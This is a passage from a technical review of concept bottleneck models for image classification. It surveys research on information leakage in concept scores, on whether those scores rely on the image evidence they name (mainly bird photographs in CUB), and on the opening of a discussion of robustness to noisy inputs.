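Mahinpei and colleagues explain that a score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", and different digits lie at different distances. The scores for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with an image's position along the direction in which the images vary most. That position alone is enough to predict whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy.

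Leakage grows with the number of concepts, even when the concepts are meaningless. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues drew random flat boundaries through the space of images and defined each "concept" as being on one side of a boundary. With one such concept, the scores predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 59.2% accuracy. With 100, they reached 92.4%, close to the 99% of a network that used the pixels directly. The true yes-or-no values of the same 100 concepts gave 78.3%, so enough arbitrary facts describe an image fairly well even without graded scores.

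Accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to whether the concepts are relevant. In a third experiment, the true concepts predicted the label with 74.5% accuracy, but the predicted scores reached 95.9%. Passing the scores through a sigmoid lowered accuracy to 89.5%, although the concepts and the task were the same.

### Joint training and missing concepts

Joint training encourages leakage because the label loss also shapes the concept scores. If a model can't distinguish the two seabirds, it gives each a probability of 0.5, and the label loss is 0.69. Giving the birds concept scores of 0.58 and 0.51 reduces the label loss to 0.03. The concept loss is lowest when both scores are near 1, but a score of 0.51 gives a concept loss of 0.67. With λ = 0.01, this adds less than 0.007 to the total loss, about a hundredth of the reduction in label loss.

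The incentive is strongest when the concept list omits something the label depends on. Mahinpei and colleagues built a task with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the label was "yes" if at least two of them were true. They gave a jointly trained bottleneck only two of the concepts. When those two agree, they determine the label, and when they disagree, either label is equally likely, so the best possible accuracy from the two concepts alone is 75% and the best possible AUROC is 0.875. The bottleneck had an accuracy above 90% and an AUROC of 0.999. Each of its two scores also predicted the missing concept with an AUROC of about 0.75, although the concepts were independent and chance is 0.5.

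In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez start from the finding that a label predictor trained on predicted probabilities does better than one trained on true concepts. But the concept predictions become less accurate and interventions less effective. The authors trace the problem to insufficient concept lists and to concept predictors that are not expressive enough. One of their remedies is an autoregressive model, which predicts the concepts one at a time, using the earlier ones to help predict the later ones.

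In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) retrained several of these designs on CUB. With joint training, accuracy was 70.8% with graded (soft) scores and 65.0% with binary (hard) ones. With independent training, where the label predictor learns from true concepts, accuracy was 63.9% with soft scores and 64.4% with hard ones. Soft scores helped only when the label predictor could learn to use their exact values. Some of that benefit may not be leakage, since a score of 0.6 can also legitimately reflect uncertainty about whether a concept is present.

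### A definition and a measure

The usual definition relies on mutual information, written I(A; B), which is how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, distinguishes two forms of leakage:

task leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

inter-concept leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

Here Cᵢ is the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ is the model's score or vector for it, Cⱼ is another concept and Y is the label. If the two seabirds are equally common, knowing that a bird has webbed feet gives no information about which of the two it is, so I(C; Y) = 0. If the score separates the species perfectly, I(Ĉ; Y) is 1 bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The leakage is the difference, I(Ĉ; Y) − I(C; Y), which is also 1 bit.

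Concept bottlenecks implicitly assume that once the concepts are known, the input gives no further information about the label (I(Y; X | C) = 0). According to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), leakage arises when this assumption fails. But a complete list of concepts doesn't prevent every form of leakage. When Mahinpei and colleagues supplied all three concepts in their artificial task, each score still predicted the other two concepts with an AUROC above 0.6.

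Mutual information is hard to estimate for continuous scores and long vectors. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) makes it computable by using a decision tree as the label predictor. The method first builds a tree from binary concepts only. At a leaf, where the binary concepts can't divide the examples any further, it tries to split them by a soft score. The leakage is the resulting drop in entropy, the uncertainty about the label:

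leakage ≈ H(y) − [ (n₁/n) H(y₁) + (n₂/n) H(y₂) ]

H(y) is the entropy of the labels at the leaf, H(y₁) and H(y₂) are the entropies of the two groups after the split, and n, n₁ and n₂ are the corresponding numbers of examples. If a leaf contains 50 photographs of each seabird, its entropy is 1 bit. Splitting at a score of 0.55 produces two groups of 50, each with 45 photographs of one species and 5 of the other. Each group has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the leakage is 0.53 bits.

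### What the concept loss leaves unconstrained

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that leakage results from how these models are trained. The concept loss rewards a score for containing all the information about its concept but doesn't penalize it for containing other information. In principle, a score could encode the whole input and still predict its concept well. For example, a score of 0.9137 counts as "present", while its last three digits could identify species number 137. A linear label predictor couldn't decode those digits, so the example illustrates what the loss permits rather than what trained models typically do.

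For a true bottleneck, Almudévar and colleagues require that the score Zⱼ contain no information about the input X beyond its concept:

I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ) = 0

This requirement is stricter than ruling out task leakage and inter-concept leakage. A score that rises in brighter photographs violates it even if brightness is unrelated to the label and the other concepts.

The same problem explains why Koh and colleagues needed percentiles for their interventions. If "webbed feet" can have many different scores depending on the rest of the picture, there is no single correct number to insert. Almudévar and colleagues' minimal concept bottleneck model adds a penalty that pulls each yes-or-no concept's score towards 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. It also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The seabirds' scores of 0.58 and 0.51 correspond to logits of 0.32 and 0.04.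 The noise would mostly hide that difference, and the penalty pulls both towards 3. To correct a concept, a person inserts 3 or −3, which are typical of the values the label predictor was trained on.

If the penalty worked perfectly, the label predictor would receive no information about the image except its concepts. With an incomplete list of concepts, its accuracy could then be no higher than those concepts allow.

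### Accuracy with meaningless concepts

Bottlenecks built on models such as CLIP are easy to test for this problem because anyone can replace the concept list with nonsense or unrelated words. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* used random strings such as "yeoxs" and vocabulary from a Wikipedia article on Roman law. On 100 ImageNet classes, linear bottlenecks still reached more than 85% accuracy.

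Two linear steps in a row amount to one. If the image's internal vector is h, the concept scores are W_c h and the logits are W_f W_c h, so the single matrix W_f W_c could compute the logits directly from h. Suppose the internal vector is (3, 2) and two meaningless concepts have scores 2 × 3 + 2 = 8 and 3 + 3 × 2 = 9. These two scores are enough to solve for the original 3 and 2, so a label predictor can do anything with them that it could have done with the vector.

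*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result. If the internal vectors vary in only m independent directions, m random concepts are almost certain to preserve all the information in them, even if each vector has many more than m entries. On CIFAR-100, models using named concepts were only marginally more accurate than models using the same number of random ones.

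In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) ran the comparison on five datasets using CLIP vectors with 512 entries. Their random concepts were phrases from an English dictionary, and a language model wrote the meaningful ones. They tested both an ordinary flat bottleneck and their own design, which arranges the classes in a tree with a separate set of concepts at each branching. For example, the tree might first separate animals from vehicles and then divide the animals further. The table gives accuracy in percent.

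| Dataset | Concepts | Flat, random | Flat, meaningful | Tree, random | Tree, meaningful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 89.2 | 90.9 | 76.5 | 91.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 68.5 | 71.0 | 62.0 | 72.3 |
| UCF-101 (human actions) | 202 | 79.2 | 84.6 | 72.8 | 84.6 |
| CUB | 400 | 52.2 | 65.1 | 47.1 | 65.7 |
| TinyImageNet | 400 | 68.8 | 69.9 | 64.9 | 70.8 |

For everyday objects, meaningful concepts beat random ones by less than three points in the flat bottleneck, so its accuracy there is almost no evidence that the concepts matter. The difference was larger for human actions and largest for birds, at 13 points. In the tree, random concepts did worse than in the flat version on every dataset, while meaningful ones did about as well or slightly better. The tree also used far fewer concepts per class, about 7 instead of 57 on CIFAR-10. But even the tree reached 76.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10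 with random concepts, where guessing would give 10%.

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* proposes a different fix, adding a nonlinear step to the concept predictor so that the two stages no longer reduce to one matrix. On the 100 ImageNet classes, the nonlinear model reached 82.3% accuracy with relevant concepts, or 85.5% when it also learned to imitate a linear classifier without a bottleneck, which itself reached 91.3%. Replacing the relevant concepts with random strings lowered the imitating model's accuracy by about 25 points, so it must still have reached about 60%, where guessing would give 1%. The nonlinear step makes the choice of concepts matter more, but it doesn't stop leakage.

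The same paper also describes a check that doesn't require training a bottleneck. For each image, it takes the 100 concepts that an image-text model scores highest, turns their scores into weights with a softmax and computes the entropy of the weights. If the concepts are relevant, a few should receive most of the weight, which lowers the entropy. On ImageNet, the average entropy was 3.66 for relevant concepts, 4.50 for Roman law and 4.57 for random strings, where the maximum is 4.61. The gap was much smaller on CUB, with 4.31 for the annotated bird attributes and 4.49 for Roman law.

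A trained label predictor can also hide a mismatch between scores and the concepts they are named after. Schmalwasser and colleagues tested this with artificial pictures in 36 classes, each defined by a shape, a color and a texture. They replaced the trained label predictor with a fixed rule that gives the right class whenever the concepts are right. When the concepts came from pictures in a very different style, the trained predictor scored 100% and the fixed rule scored 21%. When an object detector supplied the concept labels, the fixed rule scored 4%, barely above chance. Schmalwasser and colleagues treat this mismatch as separate from leakage, where scores contain extra information, because either problem can occur without the other.

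### Hard concepts, side channels and information penalties

The simplest remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before passing it to the label predictor. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), models with unrounded (soft) scores did well on artificial data whose concepts contained no information about the label. With rounded scores, accuracy fell to near 0.5, as expected. The paper also tested running the concept predictor several times with parts of it randomly switched off. The soft scores still leaked information when averaged over these runs, so the paper recommends rounding each run's scores before averaging.

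Rounding concept scores to yes or no removes the information in their exact sizes but keeps the information in the pattern of answers. A jointly trained model can also give a wrong answer about a concept if that helps the label predictor. Galliamov and colleagues found that using hard (yes-or-no) concepts lowered the accuracy of a joint bottleneck by 5.8 points on CUB and 2.3 points on Animals with Attributes 2. The Oracle Impurity Score, which measures the extra information within individual concept scores, fell only from 4.69 to 4.31 on CUB.

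The tree method allows soft scores only at the leaves where hard concepts are not sufficient, and uses hard concepts everywhere else. A reader can then see which predictions depend on leakage and to what extent, but the method needs true concept labels and a decision tree as the label predictor.

A side channel, such as a set of unlabeled numbers added to the bottleneck, is meant to hold the missing information, but it may hold other information too. When Mahinpei and colleagues added one in their task with a missing concept, it didn't consistently learn that concept, and in some runs it contained information about the two named concepts.

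*Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2023) proposes three ways to keep the side channel from duplicating the concepts. One transforms the concepts and the side channel so that their entries are uncorrelated, and another penalizes correlation between them. The third penalizes an estimate of their mutual information, because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

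They also propose testing the separation by replacing one part at a time. On CIFAR-100, for example, the concepts can be 20 broad categories, each containing five classes. The category alone allows 20% accuracy, and the side channel should identify the class within it. If an image's category is replaced with that of a random other image, accuracy should collapse. If it doesn't, the side channel must also contain the category.

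Information penalties are meant to remove the leak during training. Galliamov and colleagues' penalty reduces I(X; C), all the information the concept scores contain about the input, and relies on the other losses to preserve the useful part. The table shows their results on CUB for one of two versions of the penalty. The intervention-aware CEM is a concept embedding model with additional training for corrections.

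| Model | Accuracy | With penalty | Impurity | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, soft | 70.8% | 72.7% | 4.69 | 2.01 |
| Joint, hard | 65.0% | 65.4% | 4.31 | 2.59 |
| Independent, hard | 64.4% | 68.9% | 3.77 | 3.58 |
| Autoregressive | 76.1% | 77.7% | 3.90 | 2.84 |
| Intervention-aware CEM | 75.9% | 77.8% | 8.74 | 6.15 |

The penalty reduced impurity without lowering accuracy, and accuracy rose more steadily as the researchers corrected more concepts. But the soft joint baseline is weak, since Koh and colleagues reached 80.1% with the same kind of model. The paper's claim that the penalized models consistently do better is also too strong, because accuracy on Animals with Attributes 2 fell for some designs, for example from 83.6% to 82.3% for the independent hard bottleneck.

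It is also unclear why the penalty works. It is meant to reduce the information that the scores contain about the input, but by the researchers' own estimates, scores from ordinary bottlenecks sometimes contained less than scores from penalized ones. The researchers suggest that ordinary bottlenecks discard useful information as well as useless information.

A short concept list affected impurity more than the penalty did. When Galliamov and colleagues removed the most predictive half of the concepts, the soft joint model's impurity rose from 4.69 to 16.29, and the penalty reduced it only to 13.26.

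### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that if the concept list is incomplete, a model needs some leakage to be useful. With only 22 concepts for the 200 bird species, an independent bottleneck classified 47.6% of photographs correctly. A model with the same concepts and a side channel of 500 unlabeled numbers classified 73.3% correctly, and its concept predictions were almost as good (average AUROC 0.937, compared with 0.939).

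Such leakage is benign only if it meets two conditions. The extra information R must cover what the concepts leave out, which Espinosa Zarlenga writes as I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The model's information about each concept must also sit in the part of the representation that an intervention overwrites. Otherwise, a person could correct "webbed feet" while a copy of the old value remained elsewhere.

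Even then, the label predictor may not respond to corrections. Several leaky models trained on the 22 concepts barely improved when Espinosa Zarlenga corrected their concepts, including the one with 500 extra numbers. The proposed solution is an additional loss, which is the ordinary label loss computed after setting every concept to its true value:

L_int = L_Y(f(g(x | C := c)), y)

With a large weight on this loss, the same models responded well to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga also applied it to an ordinary network with no concept loss, setting 22 of its internal numbers to the true concept values during training. Those numbers came to predict their concepts with an average AUROC of 0.81, and the network responded to corrections. The suggested explanation is that keeping each concept where the correction will appear is simpler than learning a second code for it elsewhere.

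Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five concepts with the largest weights for each species to see whether leakage had changed how the model used its concepts. On average, the leaky model trained with the additional loss shared 4.31 of the five with the independent bottleneck. Two independent bottlenecks with different random starting points shared 4.45, while a leaky model trained without the additional loss shared only 2.01.

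This shows that the named concepts still matter, but not how much the 500 other numbers contribute together. Those numbers must contribute a great deal, because after several corrections the leaky model was more accurate than the independent one with all 22 concepts correct. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete list, no concept model can fully explain its predictions. An incomplete list cannot fully explain the bird's species, but an independent bottleneck with hard concepts computes its answer from the 22 concepts alone, so they explain that answer completely, even when it is wrong.

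The defense works best when important concepts are missing, the model has trained with corrected concepts, corrections leave the extra information intact, and the user mainly wants accurate answers that respond to corrections. It also depends on the inputs being familiar, since leakage can make interventions unreliable when the inputs change. It doesn't help someone who needs to know that the answer depends only on the named concepts, because the unlabeled numbers could carry information about the water behind the bird. Espinosa Zarlenga sets such shortcuts aside as a general problem of neural networks.

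## Do concept scores depend on the evidence they name?

A concept score can match its annotation every time and still depend on the wrong part of the image. If a model recognizes a bird's species from its head and infers "webbed feet" from the species, a birdwatcher who inspects the feet isn't checking the evidence the model used. A score is grounded if it depends on the evidence a person would use to judge the concept.

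Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, looked for this problem in bottlenecks trained on the CUB photographs. They made saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to a score. Their main method, integrated gradients, gradually changes a baseline image (here random noise) into the photograph and adds up how sensitive the score is to each pixel at each step. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and none of the three saliency methods they used highlighted the leg for "leg color".

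The maps were equally poor for joint and independent bottlenecks. In an independent bottleneck, the label loss never reaches the concept predictor, so the incentive that drives leakage in joint training can't be why the bird concepts failed to depend on the right parts. Yet independent training mostly prevented leakage in a test on the knee x-rays, which used models with only one concept each. A predictor given the concept's true value had an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The independent bottleneck did about as well (0.58 to 0.79), but the joint one had an error of only 0.44 to 0.50, a clear sign of leakage.

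This evidence is a few example pictures, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspected that existing saliency methods might not suit bottlenecks. Later studies counted how often the saliency maps were wrong and tested what happens when the evidence for a concept is removed.

### Comparing the maps with body parts

CUB records where 15 body parts are in each photograph. *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) uses these locations to score each concept's saliency map. It draws a box of 90 by 90 pixels around the map's peak and checks whether the box contains the annotated part. The concept trustworthiness score is the percentage of boxes that do, averaged over concepts.

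Standard bottlenecks scored between 18.9 and 26.2 with five convolutional networks, and between 11.7 and 13.7 with three vision transformers. If the images were the usual 224 by 224 pixels, the box covered 16% of the picture, so a randomly placed box would have scored about as well as the transformers. Bottlenecks with yes-or-no concepts, a common remedy for leakage, scored between 10.4 and 28.1, so the remedy did little to improve grounding.

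A low score could also mean that the saliency map doesn't accurately show what the model relied on. Removing the evidence from the image avoids this problem. For one photograph, a model gave "gray forehead" a probability of 86.4%. When Huang and colleagues removed the bird's head, the probability was still 82.7%.

They suspected that the cause was average pooling, which blends all locations of the image into one vector before the model predicts concepts. Their model instead compares each location with 2,000 learned prototypes, keeps the best match for each prototype and predicts the concepts from those matches. Additional losses encourage the internal features to stay aligned with the image, and concepts about the same body part to use the same location. The score rose to between 42.4 and 70.5, and species accuracy did not fall. The comparison may favor the new model, because its maps come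 from its own prototypes and the other models' maps come from a post-hoc method. But in a test that doesn't depend on maps, removing the relevant part also reduced concept accuracy much more with the additional losses than without them.

### Removing the evidence

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) defines a concept's local region as the smallest part of the input that is enough to determine it. A model respects locality if changes outside that region do not change the concept's score. To test this, the researchers blacked out either the part that a concept names or a part that belongs to another concept, and measured the average change in the score. They used two datasets, CUB and COCO. COCO contains everyday scenes, and each concept is the presence of an object such as a bowl. A probabilistic bottleneck represents each concept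 by a distribution over vectors.

| Model | CUB, named part | CUB, other part | COCO, named object | COCO, other object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.024 | 0.008 |
| Label-free bottleneck | 0.053 | 0.052 | – | – |

Which part was missing made almost no difference on the birds. With the tail blacked out, for example, a model still predicted the tail's color, apparently from the head or body. Filling the masks with average colors instead of black gave similar results. The standard bottleneck did somewhat better on COCO, where a bowl can appear with or without a spoon.

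Raman and colleagues recommend concept embedding models and probabilistic bottlenecks as a partial remedy, but their own results are mixed. They tested both designs and a standard model on an artificial task with independent triangles and squares, and all three identified every shape correctly. The recommended designs resisted adversarial changes better. When the researchers searched for the change outside a shape's region that would alter its score the most, they could shift the standard model's scores by 1.00, the maximum, and those of the two recommended designs by 0.72 and 0.64. But masking shapes showed that the recommended designs were worse at separating one shape's evidence from another's. The standard model's scores changed by 0.500 when the named shape was masked and by only 0.052 when another one was. For the concept embedding model, the changes were 0.380 and 0.355.

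Label-free bottlenecks, which take their concept scores from models such as CLIP, have the same weakness. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, blacked out the region showing each concept present in a CUB photograph. The concept scores of two existing designs kept 87% and 90% of their value on average, even though one had been trained using an object detector's boxes.

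A black rectangle is unlike anything in the training data, so a model's output for an image containing one may be hard to interpret. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoided this problem by comparing unaltered photographs. They chose pairs of classes and a part that is typical of the first class but not the second. On CUB, CLIP's average score for the part was 15.58 when the part was visible in a photograph of the first species and 15.61 when it was not. For the second species, it was 12.73. The score depended on the species, and whether the part was visible made almost no difference. On ImageNet, the corresponding averages were 19.35, 19.18 and 14.82.

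### Why the wrong evidence works

The concept loss rewards correct scores wherever they come from, and in many datasets the other concepts are enough to produce them. Raman and colleagues prove a bound for this. Suppose a model already knows several concepts perfectly, and s of their values serve as clues to another concept, such as the tail's color. Each clue gives the right answer with a probability of at least 1 − α when it applies, and it applies to at least a share β of the images. Then some predictor that uses only the clues has an error of at most

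α + (1 − β)ˢ

The second term is the chance that no clue applies, if the clues are independent. With ten clues that are each 95% reliable and apply to 30% of images, the bound is 0.05 + 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.08. A model could therefore predict the tail's color with about 92% accuracy without using the tail.

CUB's class-level labels are an extreme case, because the species alone determines all 112 of them. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (October 2026), Saralajew, Poeta and colleagues compared these labels with the original per-image annotations and found that the two agree on about 82% of image-concept pairs. Keeping only the annotations marked "definitely" raises agreement to just 84%, so annotator uncertainty is not the main cause of the disagreements. In nearly two thirds of them, the annotator saw a concept that the class-level label marks as absent, which can happen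 when only a minority of the species' photographs show it.

The models in the audit nevertheless matched the class-level labels about 95% of the time. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model relying on visible evidence would match only about 82%, so anything well above that must come from recognizing the species. This is a little too strong, because some of the disagreements behind the 82% figure are annotators' mistakes, which a model that looked at the right evidence wouldn't repeat. But mistakes would have to account for most of those disagreements for good perception to explain the 95%, and many of the named parts are hidden or out of the frame.

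The researchers also trained three kinds of classifier to identify the species from the per-image annotations alone. The best was right 37.5% of the time, whereas concept bottlenecks and concept embedding models often exceed 70% on CUB. The researchers treat 37% as the middle of a reference band, not a ceiling. The annotations contain errors, and a yes-or-no label for "red belly" discards the exact shade, which a model could legitimately use.

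### Accuracy that bypasses the scores

Part of the difference between 37% and 70% could come from information that is missing from the concept scores. To measure this, Saralajew and colleagues trained a linear classifier, or probe, to predict the species from a trained model's scores and compared its accuracy with the model's. A concept embedding model (CEM) trained on class-level labels reached 76.9% and its probe 69.7%, a gap of 7.2 points. With per-image labels, they reached 67.5% and 52.2%, a gap of 15.3 points. Probes trained on the CEM's concept vectors instead reached 75.0% with class-level labels and 68.6% with per-image labels, so the vectors contained nearly all of the information missing from the scores.

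The standard bottleneck had gaps of 3.6 and 1.0 points. Its label predictor receives only the concept scores, so these gaps probably reflect differences between the probe and the model's own label predictor. Similar differences could explain up to half of the CEM's smaller gap, but hardly any of the larger one.

These gaps leave most of the accuracy unexplained. Even the probes on concept scores reached 52% to 70%, well above the reference band, so the scores must contain species information that the annotations lack.

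### Shrinking what each feature can see

To find the source of that information, Saralajew and colleagues limited how much of the photograph each concept score could depend on. The features of an ordinary image network such as ResNet-50 can draw on most or all of the image. BagNet is a convolutional network whose features each depend on one small square patch, whose size the designer chooses. The concept score is the best match anywhere in the image:

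sᵢ = maxₚ cos(zᵢₚ, vᵢ)

Here zᵢₚ is the vector that the network computes for concept i at patch p, and vᵢ is a learned vector for that concept. If the patches score 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4 for "red wing", the concept's score is 0.7 and depends only on the second patch. The researchers trained these models only on class-level concept labels, then used a probe to predict the species from the scores.

| Patch size in pixels | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from concept scores |
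|---|---|---|
| Up to the whole image (ResNet-50) | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 | 76.2% | 15.9% |

With patches of 33 pixels, the scores identify the species about as well as the annotated concepts do. Most of the additional information in ResNet-50's scores therefore seems to come from beyond a local patch. The loss of concept accuracy is harder to interpret. Some of it is real, because a nine-pixel patch can't show the pattern of a wing or the shape of a bill. But a model that can no longer recognize the species will also stop predicting species-typical concepts that are out of sight, which counts as an error under the class-level labels.

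Saralajew and colleagues caution that replacing the network may change more than the patch size, and they note that they did not test every combination of design choices. They treat the results as evidence about where the information enters, not as an exact breakdown of a standard model's accuracy.

Even with small patches, training jointly by adding the label loss raised the 33-pixel model's species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered its concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. Using one vector per patch for all concepts, instead of one for each concept, lowered both accuracies. This is probably because one vector can't point towards both "yellow wing" and "striped wing" unless the two concepts have nearly the same direction.

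Ordinary bottlenecks score concepts by dot product, so the length of the internal vector also affects the scores. A longer vector can raise many scores at once without matching any concept better. In a separate experiment, differences in length accounted for 99.7% of the variation in scores. Removing these differences reduced species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%, so the model had relied heavily on vector length to tell species apart.

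### The head stands in for the wing

Small patches restrict each score to a known location but don't determine which one the model uses. Each feature in the 33-pixel model depends on a single patch, so Saralajew and colleagues could trace every score to its source without a saliency method. They counted how often the best-matching patch was centered within about 34 pixels of the named body part, for one model trained on class-level labels and one trained on per-image labels.

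| Body part | Class-level labels | Per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With class-level labels, the model predicted most body, wing and tail concepts from the head. This works because the head often identifies the species, and the species determines every label. A patch on the wing is less useful, especially if some photographs labeled "yellow wing" don't show the wing.

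Per-image labels weakened the shortcut, because two photographs of the same species can now have different labels, and the difference can't be explained by the head. Success on body concepts rose from 18% to 46%, but success on tails and legs stayed close to zero. The model may simply have trouble finding these parts, which are small and often at the edge of the bird.

A stricter test used pairs of concepts that share a description but belong to different parts, such as a white belly and a white throat. It checked whether the patch for one concept was closer to its own part than to the other part. The model with class-level labels succeeded 51.9% of the time and the model with per-image labels 56.9%, where chance is 50%. All of these figures cover only concepts that were present and correctly predicted, with the part in view, so they don't measure false alarms.

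### Blurring the named part

The researchers couldn't trace the CEM's scores to patches, so they blurred the body part that each concept names and measured how much the score fell. The 33-pixel model's scores, which run from −1 to 1, fell by an average of 0.437, compared with 0.082 for a blur at a random place. The CEM's scores, which run from 0 to 1, fell by an average of 0.034, compared with 0.017 for a random blur and 0.031 for a blur over an unrelated part. Yet the same blurs changed the CEM's predicted species in 19.4% of cases.

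A user of this CEM could see the predicted species change while the score for the blurred part barely changed. The new prediction must have come through the concept vectors or small changes in other scores. Correcting the score would also be unreliable, because a birdwatcher who looks at the wing and sets "yellow wing" to "absent" is changing a number that hardly depended on the wing. Saralajew and colleagues did not test interventions directly, but they argue that ungrounded scores remove a precondition for meaningful corrections.

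The test also confirmed that the 33-pixel model relies more on the head than on other parts. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755 and changed the predicted species in 49.4% of cases. Blurring other parts lowered the scores of the concepts that name them by only 0.135 and changed the predicted species in 13.9% of cases.

The two models had different networks, image crops and score scales, so the researchers compare each model only with its own control blurs. They also warn against treating the numbers as estimates for other datasets, since all the experiments used CUB.

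### Better labels on cards and x-rays

In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024), Furby, Cunnington and colleagues argue that the dataset causes much of the problem. They left the design of the bottleneck unchanged and trained it on pictures of three playing cards. The concepts were the individual cards, and the label was the type of poker hand. Every card named in the concept labels was visible in the picture.

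When any card could appear with any other, the models used the right evidence. The researchers traced each concept's score back through the network and found that most concepts had 70% to 80% of their positive evidence on the correct card. In a network trained without a concept loss, the figure was around 30% to 40%, about what an even spread over three cards would give.

They then fixed the three cards for each type of hand, so that the concept labels were class-level but still accurate. Concept accuracy was 99.99%, but most concepts no longer depended mainly on their own card. The two and four of hearts, for example, appeared only together, so the model could not learn from training which picture went with which name. The four of clubs appeared in two types of hand, with different cards in each, and the model located it correctly.

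This experiment separates two faults that CUB's labels combine, and it shows that accurate labels aren't enough if concepts always occur together. Raman and colleagues also found that training on more of the available concept combinations made a concept's scores vary less among images with the same true value for that concept. This held for artificial shapes, CUB and COCO.

The results on real images were weaker. On CheXpert, a collection of over 224,000 chest x-rays, per-image labels produced different maps for different findings, some within the regions radiologists had outlined, while class-level labels produced similar maps for all findings in an x-ray. Even with per-image labels, no finding had more than about 40% of its positive evidence inside the outlines. Software extracted CheXpert's training labels from radiology reports, and the researchers counted uncertain findings as present,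 so inaccurate labels may partly explain the low overlap.

### What this means for attention regularization

An attention penalty can direct the model to the wing when it scores a wing concept, but the score may still depend on other parts of the image because, as in the Concept Transformer, earlier layers may already have mixed information between patches. *SAP-ViT* (2026) also describes this problem. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) reports that patches keep much of their spatial information until the last layer, after which they all contain the same information. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar problem in networks that compare image regions with learned prototypes. The region that such a network highlights often depends on pixels outside it.

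A loss on the location of evidence can improve a model's concept maps much more than it increases the scores' dependence on that evidence. Jeon and colleagues added such a loss to a label-free bottleneck, using CLIP to estimate which regions matched each concept. On ImageNet animals, the map score, the share of concepts whose map covered the right part, rose from 57% for an earlier label-free design to 82%. But when they blacked out that part, the concept scores kept 88% of their value, compared with 94% for the earlier design. On CUB, the map score rose from 65% to 72%, and the value kept after deletion fell from 87% to 79%. The loss did shift what the model relied on, but someone judging by the maps alone would overestimate the shift on the animal images.

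Computing the features from separate patches or parts would close this gap. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) takes a related approach and predicts concepts separately for each part of a segmented image. On CUB, however, it treats the whole image as one part, according to Saralajew and colleagues.

An attention target should help most with the audit's 33-pixel model. A patch on the wing can't contain the head, so moving the weight to the wing would also move the evidence. Saralajew and colleagues used the part locations only for testing, so their experiments don't show how well this would work. The labels would still have to fit the photograph. If the class-level label is "white belly" and the belly is out of sight, no patch contains the evidence, and the concept loss rewards the model for recognizing the species some other way. The designer would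 have to leave such cases out of the loss or label each photograph separately.

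## Do these models resist noise and changes in the input?

Concept scores often depend on the wrong evidence, but researchers have given two reasons to expect concept bottlenecks to handle changed or noisy inputs better than ordinary networks.

One reason is that classes share concepts. Suppose each of 200 equally common species always appears against its own type of background, and 20 of the species have webbed feet. A beach background then has a correlation of 1 with the web-footed species photographed on beaches, but only about 0.21 with webbed feet, because the other 19 web-footed species appear elsewhere. A network therefore gains much less from recognizing the beach when it has to predict webbed feet than when it has to predict the species.

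Sharing a concept across species makes the background shortcut harder to learn but doesn't remove it. With class-level labels, each background in this example still determines the species, and the species determines every concept. A network that memorized the 20 backgrounds of the web-footed species would predict "webbed feet" perfectly on the training images.

The other reason is that the concept layer is narrow. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and the usual CUB bottleneck passes on 112, so most irrelevant variation should get lost on the way. Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness*, turn this into a mathematical argument. They define a model's vulnerability as the size of the gradient of its output with respect to its input, which in a bottleneck is the size of a product:

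V = ‖∇ₓ f(g(x))‖ = ‖∇ₓ g(x) · ∇_c f(c)‖, with c = g(x)

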